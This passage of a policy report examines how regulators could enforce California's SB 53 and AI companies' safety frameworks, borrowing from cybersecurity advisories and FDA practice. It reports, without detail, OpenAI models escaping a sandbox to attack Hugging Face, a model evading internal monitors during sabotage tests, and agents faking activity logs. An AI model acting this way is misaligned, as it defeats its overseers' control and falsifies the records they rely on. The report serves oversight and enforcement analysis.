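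The duty may have begun even earlier, with the July attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several specialists who thought the OpenAI models involved met the Critical definition. OpenAI did not directly say whether they did. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High (one level below Critical), and a more capable unreleased model. Astra was not involved. If OpenAI has kept the unreleased model, a new test could help settle whether it had reached Critical. But one of the two routes to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it is unclear whether those used against Hugging Face would qualify.

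OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. A regulator might consider that too dangerous, but the release would breach the framework only if the remaining risk exceeded what OpenAI considered acceptable. OpenAI promises to document why it accepts a model's risks. The attorney general could demand that document and compare it with the test results. If the two contradicted each other, the case would be much stronger.

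### The Midas Project's allegations

A real dispute over similar wording began in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a precaution taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not implemented the safeguards the rating required. These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research.

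OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber ability also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

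The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text. In the framework's table, the column listing the required safeguards sets no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI explains the risk. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because part of the reason for the safeguards no longer applies if the model cannot act independently for long.

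Even if the Midas Project is right about the wording, an enforcer would have to prove other elements. The framework requires these safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", so the enforcer would need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model and what protections were in place. Outsiders could see little of either. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy. In a lawsuit, however, the attorney general would normally have to prove the breach, and weak evidence that the model lacked autonomy would not prove that it was autonomous.

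The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. It did not say whether it agreed with the Midas Project.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a second allegation, which the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out three risk tiers for each of three categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It lists no tiers for a fourth category, harmful manipulation, and the group could find none in the reports that accompanied the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

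A lawyer with no technical training could check most of this allegation by reading the published documents. But missing tiers are not automatically a breach, because OpenAI promises to use them only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. SB 53's separate duty to publish summaries of risk assessments may give the attorney general a better argument. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so the attorney general could ask where it published a summary of those estimates. OpenAI might point to its published tests of Astra's alignment, and the dispute would then be about whether those tests were enough.

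### An incident that fell outside the reporting duty

The attack on Hugging Face was real, but that did not make it reportable under SB 53. Mission Local reports that an official from the state's emergency services office told an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the statute's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A test proving that the models could hack a company would not establish such harm.

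As an exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the exception to exclude the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Mission Local cites METR's finding that agents in OpenAI's systems faked parts of their activity logs. An enforcer could argue that this faking falls within the exception, but would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk.

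Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI called on lawmakers in August to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". The attorney general opened a formal investigation into the attack and then served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. A capability test can support the claim that the models were dangerous, but proving that OpenAI misled the public depends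 on its statements, its monitoring records and what its staff knew.

### Claims that a test can check directly

Enforcers have had an easier time with companies that made specific claims about how well their products worked. In December 2024 the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which had claimed that its face-recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and had no gender or racial bias. NIST had already tested IntelliVision's algorithms. The FTC alleged that they were not among the 100 best that NIST had tested, and that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC could use these existing results without having its own face-recognition laboratory.

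The FTC's case against Workado, announced in April 2025, was even simpler. Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that it was only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the tool to work on academic writing but marketed it for much broader use. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. A tool that was really 98% accurate would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 90 or fewer of 100 texts right.

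Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after finding that its accuracy figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures if it advertises them.

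An investigator with no machine-learning training could ask Pieces how many summaries it had checked and what it counted as a severe hallucination. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no severe hallucinations to support its claim. If it had checked only a few thousand, the claim would lack adequate support, even if nobody knew the true error rate.

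In all three cases, the company had made a measurable claim about the performance of a product it was already selling. The enforcer could also ask whether the company had enough evidence when it made the claim, and did not have to predict a disaster or prove that anyone had suffered an injury. A case about severe future harm is much harder because the enforcer may have to show that a disaster is foreseeable, that the model would contribute materially to it, and that the company's precautions were inadequate. Experts may disagree widely on each of these points.

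These cases are imperfect precedents because all three ended in settlements, so no judge tested the evidence. But some AI safety claims are similar to the claims in those cases. If an evaluator repeated OpenAI's jailbreak tests on the same version of Astra and found a refusal rate of 60% instead of the 91.5% OpenAI reported, an agency could investigate the difference much as the FTC investigated Workado. OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" would be far harder to disprove, because it depends on the company's judgement of what is sufficient.

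### Do binding frameworks reward vague promises?

A company that writes its own legal duties has a reason to make them vague. An enforcer can check whether the company kept a promise to stop training at a certain test score, but a promise of "appropriate" mitigations lets the company defend almost any decision. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI relied on the ambiguity of wording it had written itself.

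SB 53 also lets developers change their promises without the state's permission, though a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. According to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development. Competition may explain this as well as legal risk does. Some of the vagueness is also older than the law. OpenAI published its High and Critical definitions in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, and the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague".

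The argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that companies understand their models best and can update the rules faster than a legislature can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to generate evidence for later policy. In their view, California still has to decide how much detail a framework should contain.

The law also puts some limits on vagueness. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds and the safeguards that follow from them. The attorney general could argue that a document too vague to do this does not comply. A vague statement can also be misleading, and under consumer law an enforcer can rely on how a reasonable reader would understand it. But these arguments are harder to win than one based on a clear promise, so for now a company probably lowers its legal risk by promising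 less.

California could reduce that advantage by requiring companies to state, for each threshold, which test they use, what score triggers action, what they will then do and by when. OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. If it had to publish them, a lawyer could compare a score with the published threshold instead of arguing about what "hardened" means. Companies would still need to change the test when models became too capable for it, and to act on other evidence of danger when a score was too low to trigger action.

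## How cybersecurity advisories turn severity into deadlines

Cybersecurity agencies already have rules that connect a technical finding to a required action. A manager at a US federal agency can answer four questions about a newly reported software flaw and read the deadline for fixing it from a table. The manager does not need to understand how the flaw works, because specialists have usually answered most of the questions.

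Someone finds a flaw and reports it, usually to the software's maker. An authorised body, often the maker itself, gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that everyone can refer to it consistently. Analysts score its severity, and the maker or a government agency publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and the fix. If attackers use the flaw, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber agency, can add it to a public catalogue. Federal agencies then have to fix it by a set date.

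A CVE number does not prove that a flaw exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security firm JFrog checked 55 numbered flaws from one online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the US government's official database, and one had the maximum severity score. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's CVE total passed that number in November. Even the genuine flaws are too numerous to fix all at once, so organisations need some way to decide which to fix first.

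### What the severity score measures

Most organisations start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much an attack would damage the data. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and higher scores are Critical.

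Suppose a flaw in Fernway, an invented program that federal clinics use to book appointments, lets an attacker take complete control of the server by sending it one message over the internet. The formula gives 5.87 points for impact and 3.89 for ease of attack, which add up to 9.76 and round up to 9.8, rated Critical. If the assessor decides that a staff member must first open a malicious page, the ease-of-attack figure falls to 2.84 and the score to 8.8, rated High.

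None of the eight questions covers whether anyone is attacking Fernway or what would happen to patients if the server failed. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Optional extra scores can account for local conditions, but many organisations never use them.

The answers also vary between assessors. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One flaw made a web page run malicious code whenever someone visited it. When asked whether the attack needs a user to do something, 58% said yes, and the statistical measure of agreement was 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement. Assessors also had to decide whether an attack affects anything beyond the flawed component, which CVSS calls Scope. They split about 60% to 40% on this for every flaw the researchers examined.

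Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 ratings, 51 (43%) changed. Neither years of experience nor the official training course made a measurable difference, although few participants had taken the course. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

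Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had called troublesome, so assessors probably agree more about other flaws. Version 4.0 has also dropped the Scope question. Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), in which eight people worked through two practice cases and then assessed 25 threats to a payment system for AI agents. Pairs of assessors agreed on the severity band 92% of the time. That figure is not corrected for chance agreement, but practice cases take little effort and seem worth copying. An enforcer who receives a severity label for an AI finding should ask for the answers behind it, because a single disputed answer may have decided the label.

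### The catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA set up its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021 because severity scores were a poor guide to what attackers do. CISA noted in its guidance to *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalogue, that attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws. Attackers also combine low-scoring flaws to get further into a network, so fixing only those rated Critical leaves openings.

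A flaw enters the catalogue only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines exploitation as running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts and attacks on decoy computers count, but scanning for the flaw does not, nor does a researcher's demonstration that an attack would work. By that standard, AISI's Zero Energy test would be a demonstration, while the July attack on Hugging Face would be exploitation.

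Under the 2021 directive, federal civilian agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. An agency that could not apply the fix had to take the affected system off its network. Two weeks was often too long, because CISA's figures showed that half of the exploited flaws came under attack within two days of disclosure. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

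On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a new directive, BOD 26-04, which Executive Gov reports supersedes and revokes the 2021 one. According to FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must follow the new timetable from 7 December 2026. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of answers:

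| Is the flaw in the catalogue, and is the system exposed to the internet? | Partial control, attack not automatable | Total control, attack not automatable | Partial control, attack automatable | Total control, attack automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
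| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

The Fernway flaw gives an attacker total control, and the attacker could automate the attack. A clinic whose server is on the internet therefore has three days to fix the flaw, even if nobody has exploited it yet. If the clinic disconnects the server, it has 60 days. Once the flaw is in the catalogue, disconnecting the server no longer extends the deadline, and the clinic must also check whether someone has already broken in.

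CISA can also set shorter deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, it gave agencies until Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a common web programming language (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

The timetable is simple, but the four questions can be hard to answer. CISA publishes its own technical answers, but VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found them for only 45.8% of CVE numbers. People also disagree about what counts as exposed to the internet. FedRAMP's rules for cloud companies include a sensible default for missing answers, which is to assume that an attack can be automated unless there is evidence that it cannot.

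*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

### From a score to an action

The new timetable is a short version of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method in which the answers lead to an action instead of a number. CISA (2022) urged organisations in general to use SSVC. In CISA's full version, the results are Track (fix the flaw in the normal update cycle), Track* (do the same but watch the flaw more closely), Attend (tell supervisors and fix it sooner than usual) and Act (involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible).

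The clinic's manager would go through the Fernway flaw as follows:

1. Has anyone exploited it? On the first day, nobody has, and no attack code is public.
2. Can an attacker automate the attack? Yes, because one message is enough.
3. How much control does the attacker get? Total control of the server.
4. How much do the organisation's work and the public's well-being depend on the system? Booking supports the clinic's work, but doctors could treat patients without it for a few days, so the answer is medium.

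These answers lead to Track. Suppose that a researcher publishes working attack code on the fifth day and criminals start using it on the ninth. Only the first answer changes:

| Day | What has happened | CVSS score | Clinic's result | Result for an office that only books meeting rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maker discloses the flaw and releases a fix | 9.8 | Track | Track |
| 5 | Someone publishes attack code | 9.8 | Track* | Track |
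| 9 | Criminals use it | 9.8 | Act | Attend |

The score is the same on each day because it depends only on the flaw. With the tree, two organisations can reach different results on the same day, and each can identify the answer that caused the difference. A lawyer who disagrees with the tree's result can ask who decided that the booking system was of medium importance, and on what grounds, which makes the result much easier to challenge than a score of 9.8.

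On the first day, the clinic can wait for its normal update under the full tree, but has only three days under the 2026 timetable. In its announcement, CISA explains the urgency by saying that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

Replacing a severity score with a decision tree changes which flaws come first. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared several systems and found that CVSS and SSVC agreed no more often than chance. Some disagreement is expected, since SSVC covers attackers and consequences and the CVSS base score does not. An agency should not assume that a tree will give roughly the same priorities as the score it replaces.

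### Pacemakers and patient monitors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its handling of Abbott's pacemakers shows how a sector regulator can use a technical finding. On the same day in August 2017, the FDA and a government cyber team whose work CISA later took over published warnings that an attacker within radio range of a pacemaker could change its settings or drain its battery. About 465,000 of the devices were in use in the United States.

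The cyber team described and scored the flaws. Unauthorised access to the pacemaker scored 7.5, but draining the battery scored only 5.3, which is Medium, although a flat battery could kill a patient who depends on the device. The FDA then weighed the danger of an attack against the danger of the fix, a software update that took about three minutes in a clinic. In Abbott's earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would fail if every patient had the update.

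The FDA knew of no patient harmed by a hacker. It recommended that patients discuss the update with their doctors at their next regular visit, and advised against removing the devices. Although the flaw had a High score, the deadline was the next appointment because the FDA had information about the patients that the score didn't include.

The FDA had also used an outside test report as evidence against Abbott. In a warning letter that April about the company's defibrillators and home monitors, it found that Abbott had not properly included the results of a 2014 third-party security assessment in its own risk assessments. The violation was in how Abbott had handled the report, so the FDA did not have to prove that anyone had attacked a patient.

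To make scores more useful for medical devices, the non-profit MITRE wrote a CVSS rubric under contract to the FDA, which approved it in 2020. The assessor answers questions about whether an attack could affect patient records, diagnosis and monitoring, or treatment. Someone who knows the device but has little security training can answer many of these questions, and the answers lead to the CVSS values. The result is still a severity score, so the regulator has to consider the likely harm to patients separately.

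In guidance from 2016, the FDA also asks manufacturers to tell customers about an unacceptable security risk within 30 days of learning of it, and to fix it within 60. A manufacturer that meets both deadlines, shares information about threats, and knows of no serious injuries or deaths can avoid filing a formal report with the FDA.

The case of Contec's CMS8000, a Chinese-made patient monitor, was harder because there was no patch. In January 2025 CISA announced that the monitor contained a "backdoor" that could download and run files from a fixed internet address, and that it sent patient data to the same address. The FDA gave hospitals and carers instructions that a nurse could follow without knowing what a backdoor is. Users should first check whether they relied on the monitor's remote features. If they did, they should unplug it and stop using it. Otherwise, they should disconnect it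 from the network and use it only at the bedside.

The security firm Claroty agreed that the monitor was dangerous but disputed the word "backdoor". It found the same address in the product's manual, as a setting for the hospital's own central system, and thought bad design was more likely than malice. The monitor needed disconnecting either way, so the advice stayed the same. But a prosecutor would need to know which explanation was right before accusing the company of planting the code.

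### When a warning counts as notice

A public advisory can also make it harder for a company to argue in a later court case that it did not know about a danger. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, free software built into a vast number of products. The flaw had the maximum CVSS score of 10, and attackers were already using it. On 4 January 2022 the FTC warned companies that it would use its "full legal authority" against those that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from this or similar known flaws.

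The FTC gave the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that received an alert in March 2017 about a critical flaw in its software. Its security team ordered staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody made sure they did. Attackers got in through the flaw and took data on about 147 million people. Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle the resulting cases with the FTC, a federal financial regulator and the states.

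The alert helped show when Equifax learned of the danger and that a fix was already available. Both facts bear on whether its conduct was unfair under consumer law. An advisory cannot prove the rest of the case, because a company might not use the affected software or might have blocked the attack another way. The FTC's Log4j warning created no new duty, and CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies. Wiley Rein worries that people will mistake those deadlines for a schedule everyone must follow. Even so, a private company that took six months to fix a flaw that federal agencies had to fix in three days would probably need to explain why.

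AI evaluators could give notice in the same way. Suppose an institute sends a developer a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, and the developer does nothing for three months. If someone then uses the method to cause harm, the institute's message is evidence that the developer knew. It would be much weaker evidence if it said only that the model had "concerning cyber capabilities", because the developer could reply that it could not have known what to fix. The message should therefore give the model version, the steps to reproduce the problem and at least one possible remedy, and the institute should keep proof of who received it and when. If the finding is too dangerous to publish, only its recipients have notice.

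### Where a model's ability differs from a software flaw

A method for getting round safeguards is quite similar to a software flaw. It affects particular versions of a product, and the developer is responsible for it and can often fix it. The cybersecurity process could handle such findings with few changes.

A dangerous capability differs from a software flaw because it may be the reason people buy the model. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to the people who repair them and to attackers. A developer may be unable to remove this capability without making the model worse at programming, so there may be no equivalent of a patch. CISA would list a software flaw only if it had a clear remedy, and many dangerous capabilities would not meet that requirement.

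Sometimes nobody can withdraw the model either. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access within hours, much as a hospital can unplug a monitor. But once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall the copies. If the model has a dangerous cyber ability, an enforcer could still warn likely victims, perhaps by telling network owners to install updates faster. If the model can help with biological weapons, the enforcer might ask companies that make DNA to order to check their customers more carefully. But those companies did not build the model, and the enforcer may have no power over them.

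The catalogue's requirement for proof of exploitation would also cause trouble. It is reasonable for most software flaws, because defenders can learn from the first attacks, but the proof would come too late if one success could kill thousands of people. The 2026 timetable is a better model here, since it sets a three-day deadline for the most dangerous exposed flaws even if no one has exploited them yet.

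The following tree applies these ideas to capability findings. It is only an illustration: no agency uses it, and the time limits are invented.

| Could one success cause severe harm that nobody can undo? | Can outsiders get the ability from the model now? | Has anyone used it to cause harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | Track: keep the report and ask for a new test of the next version |
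| No | Yes or no | Yes | Attend: within 14 days, ask the developer for its records and its plan to prevent more harm |
| Yes | No | No | Attend: within 14 days, check the safeguards and the security of the model |
| Yes | Yes | No | Act: within 3 days, senior officials decide whether to seek restrictions or warn likely victims |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes | Act: as above, and preserve the evidence |

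The enforcer should send its order or warning first to the developer if the developer still controls access to the model, and otherwise to the people who can protect likely victims. In either case, it should ask for a copy of the current version before the developer changes anything. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's guidance similarly says that for serious flaws, agencies should collect the necessary evidence before they install the patch.

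Suppose an official applies the tree to AISI's Zero Energy result and decides that an attack on a hospital network could cause severe, irreversible harm. The official must then find out whether outsiders can get the ability from the released model. AISI ran its test with the safeguards off, so the official needs a second test on the public version, and perhaps another on the version for approved security users. If either test shows that an outsider could get the ability, the result changes from Attend to Act.

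The tree's questions may be as unreliable as the Scope question in CVSS, since two officials could easily disagree about what counts as "severe". Before using such a tree, an agency could give the same 20 old reports to several of its lawyers, compare their answers, and rewrite any question they often disagreed on.

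## How drug regulation separates scientific opinion from legal decision

Before a company can sell a new medicine, a regulator has to use years of clinical data to make an approval decision that will stand up in court. American and European regulators use two practices that an AI enforcer could borrow. They settle in advance what a trial has to show and how the company will analyse its data. They also put the scientific assessment in writing, so that anyone can compare it with the legal decision that follows.

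### The legal test for a drug that works

The statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *21 U.S.C. § 355* bars companies from selling a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would allow qualified experts to conclude, fairly and responsibly, that the drug has its claimed effect. The test relies on expert judgement but limits the evidence experts may use.

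FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026) summarises what makes a trial adequate. The trial needs a comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to it, precautions against bias, a reliable measure of how patients respond, and a sound analysis. These features separate the drug's effect from other causes of improvement, such as the placebo effect. An uplift study needs a comparison group for the same reason.

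A lawyer can check for most of these features without medical training. In *Warner-Lambert v. Heckler*, a court case reproduced by Justia, the makers of certain enzyme drugs had called experts who testified that the companies' studies showed the drugs were effective. In 1981 an administrative law judge reviewed the studies one by one and found that none was adequate and well-controlled. The experts' confidence could not make up for the studies' flaws, and the judge ruled that the companies had not met their burden of proof.

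### Fixing the analysis before the trial

If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one will look like a success is about 40%. The company could then report that outcome as if it had been the original target. To prevent this, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the trial's written plan, or protocol, to state the objectives and the proposed methods of analysis. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation had the same wording in August 2026.

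In the draft guidance, the FDA asks the company to specify its main analysis in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. The company should also plan how to handle several outcomes or doses, and test whether its conclusion would hold if its assumptions, such as those about patients who dropped out, were wrong. The company should discuss its approach with the agency by the end of phase 2, before the large final trials.

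A company that wants more certainty can ask for a special protocol assessment, which can lead to a written agreement on the trial's design. Once testing has begun, the FDA can change the agreement only if the company consents in writing or a senior official finds a substantial new scientific issue that is essential to judging safety or effectiveness. The agreement makes it harder for the FDA to reject a design it had accepted, and for the company to switch outcomes after seeing the results.

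Planning cannot fix a trial that measures the wrong thing. The FDA prefers clinical endpoints, which reflect how patients feel, function or survive. Companies sometimes use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as a blood test or a scan, which is usually quicker to measure and is meant to predict clinical benefit. Under its accelerated approval procedure, the FDA can accept a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit. Like a proxy task in an AI evaluation, a surrogate may not predict the outcome that matters.

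### How many trials the FDA expects

By default, the FDA now expects one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as evidence from a related disease, similar drugs, or research into how the drug works. For decades it had generally asked for two trials, although Congress had allowed the one-trial route since 1997. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in February in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, when Makary was the agency's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

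The change affects the FDA's practice, not the statute, as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* pointed out on 3 December. The June guidance supports the new default but is still a draft, and even a final version would not bind the agency. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that a company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. The FDA can still ask for a second trial, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the agency may now have to justify doing so.

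In practice, the shift is smaller than it sounds. More than half of the drugs approved in 2020 already relied on a single main trial, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the change, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) notes that the February announcement came without formal guidance or rulemaking, and that the two officials who wrote it have since left. The agency was again under an acting commissioner on 1 December, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. The default could therefore change again.

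Prasad and Makary acknowledge the statistical case for two trials. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about 6 in 10,000 of passing two. But they argue that scientists now understand drugs well enough to get reassurance in other ways, and that a second trial doesn't help if both trials have a poor comparison group or the wrong endpoint.

How much a second trial adds depends on how plausible the drug was to begin with. Suppose a trial gives a positive result for 90% of drugs that work and 2.5% of drugs that do not, a likelihood ratio of 36. If half of the drugs entering such trials work, about 97% of those that pass work. If only one in ten works, the figure falls to 80%, and a second positive trial would raise it to more than 99%. The FDA accepts this point in its draft, saying it may expect a stricter significance level when the earlier evidence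 for a drug is not strong.

A second trial also protects against accidents. Clinical Supply Leader gives the example of a 4% chance that a supply failure ruins a trial's data. If two trials fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.16%. The equivalent in AI testing is a different evaluator with a separately built test. Rerunning AISI's Zero Energy test would only have repeated its router error.

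### Putting evidence next to reasons

The FDA can approve a drug only if it finds that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Reviewers record the second finding in a benefit-risk framework with four rows: the condition, current treatment options, benefit, and risk and risk management. One column covers "evidence and uncertainties" and the other covers "conclusions and reasons". A written summary then explains the overall decision.

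An agency enforcing AI rules could use the same layout. The example below returns to Corvid 3, the chatbot that helped untrained people take over accounts at a simulated shop. The chatbot and all the facts are invented.

| FDA's row, adapted | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: the threat | Last year 3,000 people complained of hijacked shop accounts. Many victims probably never complain. | The threat is serious, because most victims lost money and few got it back. |
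| Current options: existing protection | A second login step stops most attacks, but only a third of small shops offer it. | Existing protection leaves many customers exposed. |
| Benefit: legitimate use | Some small shops use the chatbot to check their own security. Nobody knows how many. | Any restriction should leave room for these checks. |
| Risk and its management | With the chatbot, 36% of beginners succeeded, against 12% without it. Real shops may be harder to attack. | The chatbot probably helps beginners. The company could limit this help to verified shop owners. |

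Someone who disagrees with the decision can point to the entry they dispute. For example, if the company showed that two-thirds of small shops now offer the second login step, the agency would know which conclusion to reconsider. The framework does not set how much weight each row deserves, so two officials could agree on every entry and still reach different decisions, but they would know that they disagreed about values rather than the test.

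### From opinion to decision in Europe

The EU separates the scientific opinion from the decision more formally. A company seeking approval for the whole EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, whose members mostly come from national medicines authorities, has up to 210 days to assess the application, excluding time the company takes to answer questions. The committee then adopts a written opinion, by majority vote if it cannot reach consensus, and attaches the views of members who disagree. The company can ask for a re-examination led by different members.

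The committee's opinion is not binding. The European Commission drafts a decision, representatives of the member states examine the draft, and the Commission then issues the binding act. If the draft departs from the committee's opinion, the Commission must attach a detailed explanation of the differences. The EU courts can review the final decision.

The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab went through most of these steps. The committee recommended refusal in July 2024. After a re-examination, it supported the drug in November for a narrower group of patients with a lower risk of bleeding and swelling in the brain. The Commission had doubts about the science, and in January 2025 it asked the committee to consider new safety information instead of settling those doubts itself. The committee kept to its opinion, and the Commission approved the drug in April.

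The EMA is also more cautious about single trials. Since 2001 it has accepted them if the results are "exceptionally compelling". In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader.

### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

In the United States, the FDA both assesses the science and makes the legal decision. For difficult cases, it can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, but it does not have to follow the vote.

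Two studies have measured how often the FDA departs from its advisory committees' recommendations. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross reported in the *Milbank Quarterly* (2019) that the FDA disagreed with 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the FDA was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* (2023) that the FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes (88%) between 2010 and 2021. It granted approval after 97% of the votes in favour of a new drug, but refused it after only 67% of the votes against.

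The periods overlap, so a change in the FDA's behaviour is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Daval and colleagues followed the drugs until late 2022, so if the FDA rejected a drug at first and approved it years later, they could count that as agreement with a favourable vote. This may explain part of the gap. Neither percentage shows who was right. The FDA chooses which drugs to send to a committee, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, so the figures may not apply to drugs in general.

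### The approval of aducanumab

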